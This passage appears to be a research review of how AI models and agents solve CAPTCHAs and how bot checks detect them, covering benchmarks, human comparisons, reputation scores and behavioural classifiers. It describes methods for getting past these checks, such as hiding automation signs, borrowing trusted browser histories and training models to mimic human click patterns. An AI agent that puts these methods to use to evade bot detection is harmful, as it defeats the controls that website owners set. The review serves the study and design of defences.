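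In some rounds, the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures fell almost to zero, but after retraining it averaged between 60% and 64%. Before retraining, its accuracy against a new attack depended on how closely the vendor could copy it. Salman and Bicakci compared a classifier trained on perfect labels with one trained on labels from the vision-language model, which labelled only about 70% of the altered pictures correctly. The classifier trained on perfect labels averaged 28.4% before retraining if the vendor could reproduce its training exactly, and 52.9% if the vendor did not know the order of the training pictures. The one trained on the model's labels averaged about 58% in both cases. The labelling errors made it different from the vendor's copy, so changes calculated for the copy worked less well on it.

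This is a real weakness in a defence based on altered pictures, but the simulation favoured the solver because the vendor targeted only the classifier, not the vision-language model that supplied the new labels. If the vendor had attacked both, the solver might have had no reliable labels to learn from. The recovery was also incomplete, as the classifier reached only 60–64%, well below its 83% on unaltered pictures.

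### What step-by-step reasoning adds

A model can also be slow because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Reasoning under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps with CAPTCHAs, using CAPTCHA-X, a benchmark of 1,839 puzzles of seven types from real websites. Each model attempted the puzzles once by giving the click positions straight away and once by describing its steps first. An answer counted only if every click was in the right place and order.

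The following averages, calculated from the paper's results, give each type of puzzle equal weight.

| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 66.8% |
| All ten models, including four open ones | 15.7% | 20.1% |

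Written steps raised the accuracy of every model in the table, though usually by less than ten percentage points. Song and colleagues report an average improvement of 38.75% relative to the starting accuracy. The averages in the table give about 28%, so Song and colleagues must have weighted the results differently.

They also conclude that reasoning helps more on harder puzzles. Part of this difference comes from measuring relative gains, which are larger when the starting score is low. On reCAPTCHA, o3 rose from 1.8% to 10.7%, a relative gain of nearly 500%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more percentage points on an icon puzzle, rising from 46.3% to 59.3%, but its relative gain was only 28%.

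Song and colleagues then built a system that scored 83.9%, counting the better of its two versions for each type of puzzle. If the system detects a grid, it rewrites the board as rows of letters so that the model can reason about text instead of a picture. Another component checks the reasoning for contradictions before the system turns it into clicks. These components address errors seen in the models' written steps, such as treating a five-by-five board as three-by-three. The version with o3 averaged 78.4%, compared with 11.9% for o3 with written steps alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the system prepared the puzzle and carried out the answer. The system also scored 85% to 100% on three types of puzzle from another benchmark.

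Preparation matters just as much in VIPER, a solver for puzzles that ask a question about a scene of objects (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026, *VIPER Strike*). One example is "Please click on the object directly below the letter 'T'". An object detector first lists each object in the scene with its shape, colour, direction and position. VIPER then extracts the letter T and the relation "below" from the question, finds the T in the list and looks for objects below it. GPT-4o receives the question with this short list of candidates and returns the place to click.

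Qi and colleagues tested the stages on puzzles from six Chinese vendors, without asking GPT-4o to write out any reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 19.6% alone, 69.6% when given the full list of objects, and 93.2% when given only the relevant objects, as selected by VIPER. Its main difficulty was evidently finding small objects and telling them apart, and the logic was fairly easy once it had a reliable list.

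VIPER is only partly a general solver, because Qi and colleagues trained its detector on 800 labelled pictures from the same six vendors, and a new shape would be missing from its list of 91 kinds of object. It handled new wording better, though its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 85.2% when the questions included synonyms, reversed relations and an extra step. The same changes lowered the accuracy of Oedipus, an earlier solver that uses a language model to break each question into steps, from 65.8% to 45.3%. Qi and colleagues did not check whether people could still answer the reworded questions easily.

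Fehrensen and Hubler's experiments help explain when reasoning is useful. They collected puzzles from darknet sites. Many visitors to these sites switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking, so the sites have little besides the puzzle to tell people from bots. In one type, the visitor picks the squares that contain insects. Grok 4.20 solved one of ten without reasoning and nine of ten with it. Without reasoning, it recognised the insects but gave the squares the wrong numbers, for instance describing one as "middle row, left" and then calling it 5 instead of 4. Reasoning made no difference on the rotation puzzles, where Grok had to estimate an angle and solved one of ten either way. Guessing would do about as well, since there are eight possible angles.

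An ordinary script solved rotation puzzles much better than the models did. It compares the picture on either side of the circular cut and finds the angle at which the two sides match best. The script solved all ten puzzles, in 0.006 seconds each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, solved seven and took 67 seconds. When the models could call the script as a tool, GPT-4o and Grok repeated its answers and solved all ten, but Gemini replaced two correct answers with wrong ones and solved eight.

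Pogorelec (2026) reported this for the news site Help Net Security in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* and blamed an instinct to overrule the tool. Fehrensen and Hubler explain it more narrowly. In their example, the picture fitted best at about 129°, but the website accepted only multiples of 45°, so the script correctly proposed 135°. Gemini detected the small mismatch and chose 315° instead, which left the picture upside down. When the researchers supplied the exact angle, Gemini accepted every answer. The weaker models did better here because they checked nothing, which would have been a disadvantage with a less reliable script. The case is a useful warning about having a model supervise a tool, but ten puzzles are too few to show how often such errors happen.

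### When a new puzzle still works

Most of these results come from models that are at least a year old, and newer ones need less help. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a browser and the kind of logic puzzle that vendors adopted after picture recognition became too easy. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal. On Bingo, where the visitor swaps two squares to complete a line, models solved 80–90%. Liu and colleagues explain that such a puzzle breaks down into small steps, and the agent can check each step before going on. Halligan relied on the same property, but its designers had to build the search themselves.

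Performance still varies widely between puzzle designs. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of interactive puzzles, including some on pages with added distractions. On those pages, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in five of the families but only 22–64% in each of the other five.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles around tasks that agents do badly, such as tracking a moving object or remembering a detail that has disappeared. The leading models solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and longer reasoning hardly helped. In one failure, on a jigsaw-like puzzle, the agent looked in the right area but pressed the submit button without dragging a piece.

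The low scores partly reflect selection, since Liu and colleagues tested candidate designs on models and kept those that proved difficult for the models. A vendor could do the same, but it would have to repeat the test whenever a better model came out. Defeating specialised solvers was much easier, because almost any change to the puzzle would do. Liu and colleagues' system can also generate endless new examples of one design. This prevents an attacker from storing the answers, but a general model that has learned to follow a moving object in one example can do the same in the next.

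## Are models as good as people, and which puzzles still defeat them?

People fail CAPTCHAs fairly often, so a model can match them without being right every time. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) measured how people perform on CAPTCHAs that websites actually use. The study gave ten CAPTCHAs to each of 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

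On reCAPTCHA's picture tests, people were right about 81% of the time and took 15 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the set-up. On hCaptcha, they were right 81% of the time on the easy setting and 71% on the difficult one. GeeTest's slider took 28 to 30 seconds and Arkose's games took 18 to 42, but neither company reports how many answers are right. The researchers had no answer key for distorted text, so they showed each image to three people and measured agreement instead. At least two people typed the same thing for 65% of the images, or 85% if capitalization is ignored.

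These results are for people willing to solve CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end. People were also slower when the CAPTCHA interrupted another task. The half of the original group who thought they were testing sign-up forms took 27% longer on average than those who knew what the study was about.

For a more natural test, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (*Dazed & Confused*, 2023) added reCAPTCHA v2 to the page where students at a Californian university create accounts and reset passwords. Over 13 months they recorded 9,141 solutions from 3,625 users, who did not know about the study. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average, and visits with a picture test took 10.3 seconds. Users got 93% of the picture tests right. Most of them were young and used computers a lot, and the tests used Google's easy setting, so these results are probably near the best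 that people achieve.

People's success rate per session was even higher. Google recorded 9,538 sessions, of which 7,629 needed only the checkbox, 1,890 ended with a correct answer to a picture test, and 19 failed. So about 99% of the users who were given a picture test passed.

Both papers also give an "accuracy" for the checkbox, 71–85% in the first and 80% in the second. These figures are the share of visitors whom Google let through without a picture test. Anyone can tick a box, so the figures measure how much Google trusted the visitors.

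Comparing people with bots, the first paper concludes that bots can be both faster and more accurate, and the second that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security and should be retired. But neither team ran a bot. Both relied on results from earlier papers: Google's 2013 network for distorted text, the 2016 attack by Sivakorn and colleagues for the checkbox (100%), and a 2020 paper by Hossen and colleagues for picture tests (85%). Those programs were tested on different puzzles from the ones people solved, in some cases before Google tightened its defences. The comparison therefore shows that programs had beaten each kind of puzzle at some point, but not that they would have beaten these people. The solvers of 2024 and 2026 are better evidence for the same conclusion.

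### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, people and models attempt the same puzzles on the same page, with the same time limit, scoring and number of tries. Few studies meet all these conditions, and a difference in any one of them can change the result considerably.

*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) turned a dice puzzle into a yes-or-no question about whether the number on the left equals the total of the dice on the right. The best model was right 95% of the time and human testers 97%, but guessing would be right about half the time. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made models type in the total, and the best general model managed 22.5%, compared with 83% for people. Slider results differ in a similar way. With some help in reading the picture, the models in *CAPTURE* gave an acceptable description of the move in 80% of slider puzzles. The models in *CaptchaArena*,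 most of them newer, had to drag the slider themselves and succeeded 13.5% to 40% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the number of tries. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on CAPTCHAs solved 70.5% of the puzzles on the first try and 86% with five tries at each.

The software between the model and the page also matters. Many researchers use Browser Use, a free program whose actions usually refer to numbered elements of the page, such as buttons. A spot in the middle of a photograph has no number. On the benchmark in *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every agent running on this program scored zero on 6 of the 18 types of puzzle, whichever model it used, so those zeros are weak evidence of what the models themselves can do.

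### What the benchmarks found

In early 2025, agents were far behind people at solving CAPTCHAs. The Open CaptchaWorld benchmark has 20 types of puzzle, which agents solve in a working browser. People solved 93.3% and the best agent about 40%, according to *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where the benchmark was developed. The agents used the Browser Use framework with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

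*COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models on 18 of the same types, this time without a browser. Each model received the picture and the instruction and returned an answer, such as a pair of coordinates. GPT-5, from August 2025, did best with 59.4%, or 60.7% when the researchers rewrote the instructions for each type. The seven models averaged 42.3%.

Wang and colleagues call a CAPTCHA type "broken" if the models solve more than 40% of its puzzles on average, and eleven types met this standard. A solver that succeeds on 40% of tries should get through about four times in five if it is allowed three tries. The researchers mostly calculated such figures from single tries instead of running repeated attempts. They had only about 15 puzzles of each type and tested no people, so their results are more useful for finding weak designs than for comparing models with humans.

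CAPTURE is much larger, with 61,464 puzzles of 25 types from 31 vendors, but its eleven models date from 2024 and early 2025. With a plain instruction, the best model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 47% across the types, compared with 96.5% for human testers. On puzzles with nine separate pictures, it scored 97%, slightly above the testers' 94%. On reCAPTCHA's sixteen-square grid, it scored 24%, while the testers scored 97%. Nearly all the models treated that grid as if it had nine squares.

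Averages like these give every type the same weight, though Zhang and Zhou cite figures in which reCAPTCHA accounts for about 90% of websites with a CAPTCHA. MirrorCAPTCHA corrects for this by weighting types according to how often they are estimated to come up. For the estimate, it identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 types and simulated a visitor following links at random. On the weighted score, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic CAPTCHAs beat the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 9.4%. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate solver for each type of puzzle, so it measures what a determined attacker could build, which may be well above what a general assistant can do.

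CaptchaArena (September 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Two people and all the models worked on the same 4,000 puzzles, 200 of each type, through the same interface. The people solved 94.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and 49.4% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 did better than GPT-5.4 despite being older, so newer models don't always score higher. The small model trained by Zhang and colleagues solved 71.7% after further training, slightly more than the best general model.

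*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 20 November 2026) tested the most recent models on 125 tasks that require spatial reasoning, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The solver can click and drag freely for up to 50 steps. Three of the authors, who had not helped to build the tasks, solved 94.1% of them (coincidentally the same figure as in CaptchaArena) and took 33 seconds on average. At a medium level of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 from September 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon from October 57.9%. At its highest level, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of one set of the tasks.

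Ding and colleagues designed these tasks because they consider the older benchmarks largely solved. They also ran nine models on Open CaptchaWorld, and all nine scored higher there than on TuringSpace. If GPT-6 Astra was one of the nine, it scored above 74% on Open CaptchaWorld, where the best agent of early 2025 reached 40%.

### Running out of time

Live reCAPTCHA sessions have a time limit, unlike any of these benchmarks. That limit made GPT-5 fail many trials in Roundtable's test, where it passed 28%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were 75 trials in all, so if each model had 25, Claude passed just one more than Gemini. GPT-5 did clearly worse than both, although it had been the strongest model in the test by Wang and colleagues, where time didn't count.

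Roundtable's agents ran on Browser Use, in which the model writes down its reasoning before each set of actions, using up some of the CAPTCHA's time limit. GPT-5 wrote more per step and took more steps than the other two models, often selecting a square, deselecting it and selecting it again. Click-and-replace puzzles made this worse for all three models. When a new picture replaced a correct one, the agents often took it for an error and tried to undo their last click. Roundtable had also told them to check every answer in a separate step before submitting it. This was sensible for accuracy but added a round of reasoning to every puzzle, so part of GPT-5's low score may come from the instructions.

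Without a time limit, longer reasoning helps some models a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate on TuringSpace rose from 29.6% at its lowest reasoning level to 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed at around 30% at every level. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, also used the least reasoning, with an average of 319 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at the medium level. Kimi K3, an open model that solved 32%, averaged 24,015 at the same level.

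To find out what goes wrong in long reasoning, Ding and colleagues collected 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two other open models. In 68% of them, the decisive mistake came within the first two steps. The models questioned the mistake at some point in 89% of the attempts but had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. In 74%, they supported it with a detail that was not in the screenshot. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, a model worked out the right square but, unable to settle how far the block would fall, submitted its first guess. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the attempts into these categories, and one of the researchers agreed with its sorting for 92% of a sample of 50.

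### Where models still go wrong

At the end of 2025, Wang and colleagues listed five types of puzzle that no model could solve reliably, even with better instructions and worked examples. The puzzles involved placing a dot, picking an area, selecting patches of a picture, adding up dice and clicking icons in order. The researchers recommended that website owners use such puzzles. CaptchaArena includes the same five types with new pictures, and within a year two of them had become much easier for the best models.

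Some models have failed to place a dot correctly even when they could describe where it should go. In Open CaptchaWorld, o3 had to put a dot at the end of a car's path. It described the goal correctly but kept clicking near the middle of the path. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 could also describe the right place and still give coordinates outside the permitted area. But in CaptchaArena, GPT-5.4 placed the dot correctly in 88.5% of puzzles. And when Ding and colleagues examined 380 failures by the three strongest models on TuringSpace, none happened because the model couldn't click where it intended.

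Sliders remain difficult, although they too depend on exact placement. People solved 99.5% of the sliders in CaptchaArena, while the best general model solved 40%. The small model trained on CAPTCHAs solved 42% on the first try and 91% within five tries. Its failed attempts evidently used the right method but landed slightly off target, so sliders are a weak defence against it if the website allows retries.

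Models have also improved at puzzles that require clicking in order. The visitor sees a row of icons and has to click the same icons in a larger picture, in the row's left-to-right order. Wang and colleagues found that models could recognise every icon and still mix up the sequence. GPT-5 solved 10% of these puzzles, or 25% after seeing two worked examples. In CaptchaArena, GPT-5.4 solved 81.5%, compared with 97.5% for people.

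Models have made less progress in matching objects to positions. GPT-5 sometimes identified the right square in its reasoning and then gave the number of a different one. Patch selection, which is similar to reCAPTCHA's sixteen-square grid, depends heavily on this skill because one wrong square fails the whole puzzle. No model in CaptchaArena solved more than 12.5% of the patch puzzles. People solved 73.5%, well below their usual rate, so a website that used these puzzles would also turn away many visitors. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports the related finding that models consistently fail when they have to compare regions of a picture or notice fine detail.

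Counting is difficult for similar reasons. In the dice puzzle, the solver has to find every die, read it and add up the numbers, so a single misread die makes the total wrong. The best general model scored 22.5% on this puzzle, compared with 94.5% on a darts puzzle where the solver chooses among five pictures instead of typing a number. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such errors by making their solver list and count every object before it acted. This raised its score by 9 to 12 percentage points over the earlier solver Oedipus, but exact counting, exact positions and ordered steps remained major sources of failure.

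Moving images cause a different problem, because most agents see a page as a series of still screenshots. A puzzle that depends on movement between two screenshots may be impossible for them, however well they understand each image. TuringSpace removes this obstacle by letting the solver step through a clip of up to 16 frames. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 54.7% of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra 52%, compared with 94.7% for people. Current models therefore have trouble following an object over time, even when they can step through the frames.

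Across all the tasks in TuringSpace, 57% of the failures by the three strongest models came from misreading the picture. Even in the tasks where a new screenshot showed the result of each move, 85 of 129 failures came from misreading the screen.

### Puzzles designed against AI

Several research groups have built puzzles around these weaknesses. The largest gap between people and models is in Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, a set of 27 puzzle families that Liu and colleagues selected because models failed them. People solved 98.8%, and the best agent, running GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. At that rate, an agent given three tries would get through about 17% of the time. However, Ding and colleagues point out that several of these puzzles rely on animation or timed clicks, which screenshots cannot convey. Agent software that captured video might raise the scores without a better model. The results are also from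 February 2026, before the models in TuringSpace came out.

Spatial CAPTCHA, by Kharlamova and colleagues, tests reasoning about three dimensions. For example, the visitor has to decide which cube a flat pattern would fold into, or what a person in the scene can see. The paper found a wide gap between people and models, but the visitor chooses from a list of answers, so a model can rule some out or guess. TuringSpace avoids this by requiring clicks and drags. Its results are still discouraging for websites, because a model that solves 74% of randomly chosen puzzles will solve at least one of three about 98% of the time.

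IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 design, hides its content in a visual illusion. Wang and colleagues report that leading models did little better on it than guessing. CAPTURE includes a set of similar puzzles with letters hidden in pictures. Human testers read 99.9% of them, while the eleven models averaged under 1%. However, the set has only 26 pictures, and all of those models are now old.

A CAPTCHA that stops general models may still be vulnerable to a model trained on it. Ding and colleagues generated 55,000 solved examples with their own puzzle generator and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. The model's score on TuringSpace rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, higher than the scores of open models more than 250 times its size. It also improved on older types of CAPTCHA that were absent from its training data. A website could try to prevent this by keeping its generator secret, but an attacker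 could still pay people to label examples.

### The state of each type of puzzle

The table below compares people with the best general model on the same puzzles, leaving out models trained specifically for CAPTCHAs. "Solved" means that the model scores higher than people or within five percentage points of them, and "hard" means that it solves less than half as many puzzles as they do. The September results are from Zhang and colleagues, the November results from Ding and colleagues, and the February result from Liu and colleagues. The September test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so some of its entries may already be too low.

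Distorted text and reCAPTCHA's nine-picture grid are probably solved too, but the figures for people and machines come from separate studies. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.5% on nine-picture grids, slightly above the students' 93%, but a human labeller marked the model's answers and Google marked the students'. The model solved only about half of the sixteen-square grids.

| State | Puzzle | People | Best general model | Published |
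|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Click the named animal | 98.0% | 100% (Claude Sonnet 4) | Sept 2026 |
| Solved | Hold a button for a set time | 98.0% | 100% (all three models) | Sept 2026 |
| Solved | Find the dartboard with a given total | 98.0% | 94.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) | Sept 2026 |
| Solved | Click a named geometric shape | 96.5% | 92.0% (GPT-5.4) | Sept 2026 |
| Solved | Select matching pictures from nine | 65.5% | 64.0% (GPT-5.4) | Sept 2026 |
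| Partly solved | Swap two squares to complete a line | 100% | 93.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
| Partly solved | Place a dot at an exact spot | 100% | 88.5% (GPT-5.4) | Sept 2026 |
| Partly solved | Click icons in order | 97.5% | 81.5% (GPT-5.4) | Sept 2026 |
| Partly solved | Spatial tasks of all kinds | 94.1% | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | Nov 2026 |
| Partly solved | Rotate an object to match another | 100% | 70.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
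| Partly solved | Follow objects from frame to frame | 94.7% | 54.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Nov 2026 |
| Hard | Drag a slider into place | 99.5% | 40.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
| Hard | Click inside the right area | 97.5% | 37.5% (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
| Hard | Add up dice and type the total | 83.0% | 22.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
| Hard | Select every patch showing an object | 73.5% | 12.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Sept 2026 |
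| Hard | Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) | Feb 2026 |

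## What does a bot check measure besides the puzzle?

Many visitors to a website with a CAPTCHA never see a puzzle. In the university study by Searles and colleagues, four in five sessions needed only a click on the checkbox, because Google had already decided that the visitor was probably human. Google can also decide that a visitor is probably a bot, so an agent that solves every puzzle may still fail the check.

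Most modern checks begin with a reputation score, which the vendor calculates from information that a program on the page collects about the visitor. In reCAPTCHA v2, the score determines whether the visitor gets a puzzle, while in v3 the website's owner decides how to use it. The default cut-off is 0.5, and the owner can give visitors who score below it a puzzle or turn them away.

Bot checks now usually score visitors without showing a puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four major services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of them on 35,786. The score-only reCAPTCHA v3 made up 67% of these, reCAPTCHA v2 25%, Turnstile 5% and hCaptcha 3%. The total number of websites with a check is higher, because many have one only on their sign-up or login page.

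Vendors use four main kinds of signal:

- **Cookies and history.** Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, and they let Google recognise a returning visitor. A signed-in account adds its age and its record on earlier CAPTCHAs.
- **Network address.** This shows roughly where a request comes from and how many others have come from the same place.
- **Browser properties.** Details such as the installed fonts and the graphics card can together single out one device. Some browsers also show signs that a program is operating them.
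- **Behaviour.** The page can record how a visitor moves the pointer, types and scrolls.

A check may also continue after the visitor has passed. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day, mostly at moments such as login and checkout, according to the company's *Introducing Precursor*. Precursor, which Cloudflare launched in July 2026, covers the rest of the visit. It keeps collecting signals such as mouse movements and keyboard timing, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026). If the behaviour changes, Cloudflare can reconsider an earlier pass, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

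### How much reputation counts

Plesner and colleagues measured the effect of cookies and browsing history by running their reCAPTCHA solver with and without a real user's browser data. The solver had to complete an average of 8.38 puzzles before Google let it through without the data, compared with 2.71 with it. The median fell from five to two, and the worst case from 58 to 8. The solver recognised pictures equally well in both conditions, so the difference came from Google's trust in the visitor. The browser data came from one person with a signed-in Google account, and the effect might be smaller for someone with less browsing history.

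Ousat and colleagues found an even stronger effect with reCAPTCHA v3. They kept the agent and its task the same and changed only the state of the browser and the account. Two agents that had failed all 20 trials in one condition passed at least 18 of 20 in another. Turnstile's results depended more on the software the agent used to control the browser. Neither system's results depended on how well the agent could solve a puzzle.

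The same study tested seven commercial solving services. All seven passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2, but on v3 they averaged 23%, and three never reached the cut-off. The researchers think this is probably because a solution produced on another computer carries little of the history on which Google bases the score. The solving trade that Motoyama and colleagues described in 2010 depended on sending the puzzle elsewhere, which is harder to do with a user's history.

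### Is the puzzle now the weakest part?

Sivakorn and Gottlieb argue that the fallback puzzle has become "the weakest link in the defense chain". Their solver always started in a fresh browser with no history or Google account, so reCAPTCHA showed it a puzzle every time, but it still got through in 92.6% of sessions. A bot that fails the scoring is therefore likely to get a picture puzzle, which free software can solve. The solving services also did far better where there was a puzzle to solve, which supports the argument.

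The 92.6% does not come from puzzle-solving alone, however, because the solver also hid some signs of automation. A program that didn't hide them might have done worse. The score also may not be a strong defence without the puzzle. Ousat and colleagues found that an agent with a trusted browser and account passed v3 at no measurable extra cost. They consider this weakness inherent, because attackers can also supply any signal that ordinary people supply without effort. The puzzle is the weakest part of the check against a bot with no reputation, and a bot that has acquired a reputation doesn't need to solve the puzzle.

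Plesner and colleagues point out that some people will never have enough browsing data to earn a good score, so a website that removed the puzzle and relied on the score alone could lock them out. The puzzle gives them another way to show they are human when the score is wrong.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHA puzzles, reports that most users of its paid versions see no puzzle, but argues that puzzles still raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. The argument about costs is weaker now that a solver can run free on a laptop, but the one about speed still has some force, because Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver typically needed about a minute to get through.

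### How often do unseen checks catch agents?

A website cannot tell from its own traffic how many agents it misses. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only visitors that identify themselves as automated or match a known pattern. An agent that resembles a person is therefore counted as a person, so researchers have to send their own bots to measure detection.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five detection systems against simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The test ran 150 sessions per system across five kinds of page, such as a sign-up form and a survey. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots. Roundtable's own product did best, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. All three use behaviour as well as device data. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which rely mainly on device and network data,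 came last.

The test included no human visitors, so a system that flagged everybody would have scored 100%. It also used bots in their default settings rather than a determined attacker. Roundtable counted a bot as caught whenever hCaptcha showed it a puzzle, unless it was an AI agent that went on to solve the puzzle. Many of the agents declined to try, so part of hCaptcha's apparent detection rate came from their refusals. Roundtable calls the figure an upper bound.

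Roundtable sells one of the five systems, so it benefits if its competitors score low. It also reports only overall rates. AI agents accounted for 50 of each system's 150 sessions, so a system could score 67% by catching every script and automation tool while missing every agent.

reCAPTCHA v3, for example, missed OpenAI's ChatGPT agent on the sign-up form, despite its relatively good overall score. It also failed to detect Operator, another OpenAI agent, according to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*. Ousat and colleagues' results suggest that such failures may depend on the browser's history as well as on the agent. A detection rate for "an agent" is really a rate for that agent in a particular browser. Turnstile's low score needs the same caution, since in *Broken Gates* it refused one agent in its default browser and accepted the same agent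 in ordinary Chrome.

### Same answer, different process

Behavioural checks can also use evidence from how a visitor answers the puzzle. Two visitors might select the same four squares of a motorcycle, one clicking them in reading order and the other starting with the front wheel and working outwards. Both answers are correct, but a detector can compare the order of the clicks with the way people usually solve such puzzles. Mistakes are informative too. In its test of reCAPTCHA's sixteen-square grids, Roundtable noticed that agents nearly always selected a perfect rectangle, whatever the shape of the object.

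*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on 97 people and 150 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four researchers work for Roundtable, which the paper lists as Proof of Human, the name of its product. People and agents completed 30 short tasks, including picture CAPTCHAs and classic psychology experiments on memory, perception and planning. They solved the CAPTCHAs at statistically indistinguishable rates, but the agents differed from people in the order of their clicks, how often they changed direction and how many extra squares they chose.

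Agents performed about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each of these 13, the researchers trained one classifier on the results and another on the process. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen person a more human score than a randomly chosen agent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.55 for the classifiers trained on results and 0.88 for those trained on process. That is a large improvement, but a website using a process classifier on one short task would still make frequent mistakes, and catching more agents would mean stopping more people.

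More capable models did not necessarily behave more like people. In three decision tasks, such as choosing repeatedly among four decks of cards, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to human behaviour than any of the three leading models. Checks that examine how a visitor completes a task may therefore have an advantage over puzzles, which tend to fail as models improve. In the same tasks, a classifier misclassified the leading models as human in at most 20% of runs.

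The advantage shrank when the researchers trained models to match the human patterns. These models passed as human in 66% of runs on average, and the best of them in 90.5%. The average fell to 39% when the classifier used features that the training had left out, and to 20% when the task was different. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* concludes that the method is robust as long as the detector's criteria are hidden from the AI. The method therefore depends on secrecy, which von Ahn and colleagues had tried to rule out by requiring a CAPTCHA's code to be public.

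The evidence about trained models comes from only three tasks, all presented as text, and none was a CAPTCHA. The human sample is also limited because all 97 people came from one online recruitment service, so "human" in this study means similar to them.

### What the checks cost people

Roundtable reports much better figures for its commercial product than those in the paper. *Invisible, continuous verification* says the product detects 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users, both on the company's own benchmark. Even at those rates, false alarms can be a large share of all alarms. If 1,000 of 100,000 visits come from agents, the system flags 988 agents and 198 people, so one flagged visitor in six is a person. If only 100 come from agents, it flags about 99 agents and 200 people. Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2% could affect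 close to 6 million visits a day.

A person wrongly flagged as a bot may lose ten seconds if they get a puzzle, or access to a service if they are blocked. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security college SANS.edu, received only a few complaints about false alarms after adding Turnstile to a website. This is mildly reassuring, although people who can't get in may leave without complaining.

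People who protect their privacy are probably more likely to be mistaken for bots. A browser that deletes its cookies looks much like the fresh browsers in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's experiment, which always received puzzles. Mozilla keeps separate counts of the CAPTCHAs Firefox users encounter in normal and private browsing, and under different privacy settings. Its documentation, *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, warns that the statistics need to be read with those settings in mind.

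The data that bot checks use to judge visitors is also sensitive. According to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, reCAPTCHA collects browsing history, pointer movements, device details and login state, and the French data protection authority found that it used excessive personal data for purposes other than security. In April 2026, Google changed its legal role under European data protection law from controller to processor, which means that it now handles the data on behalf of the website. Turnstile uses no tracking cookies, and Ullrich chose it partly for privacy, but it caught fewer bots than reCAPTCHA v3 in Roundtable's benchmark. A check that collects less data about its visitors has less evidence for telling people from bots, though two systems are too few to establish a general rule.

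Disabled people have the most to gain from a check without a puzzle. Blind people cannot use a picture grid, and people with tremors may be unable to hit small squares or drag a slider before time runs out. Some people with cognitive disabilities struggle with ambiguous instructions, and puzzles also become harder with age as eyesight and fine motor control decline. Audio CAPTCHAs have not solved the problem. United Nations University cites a 2010 study in which they took 28.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 for visual ones, and up to half of the listeners gave up.

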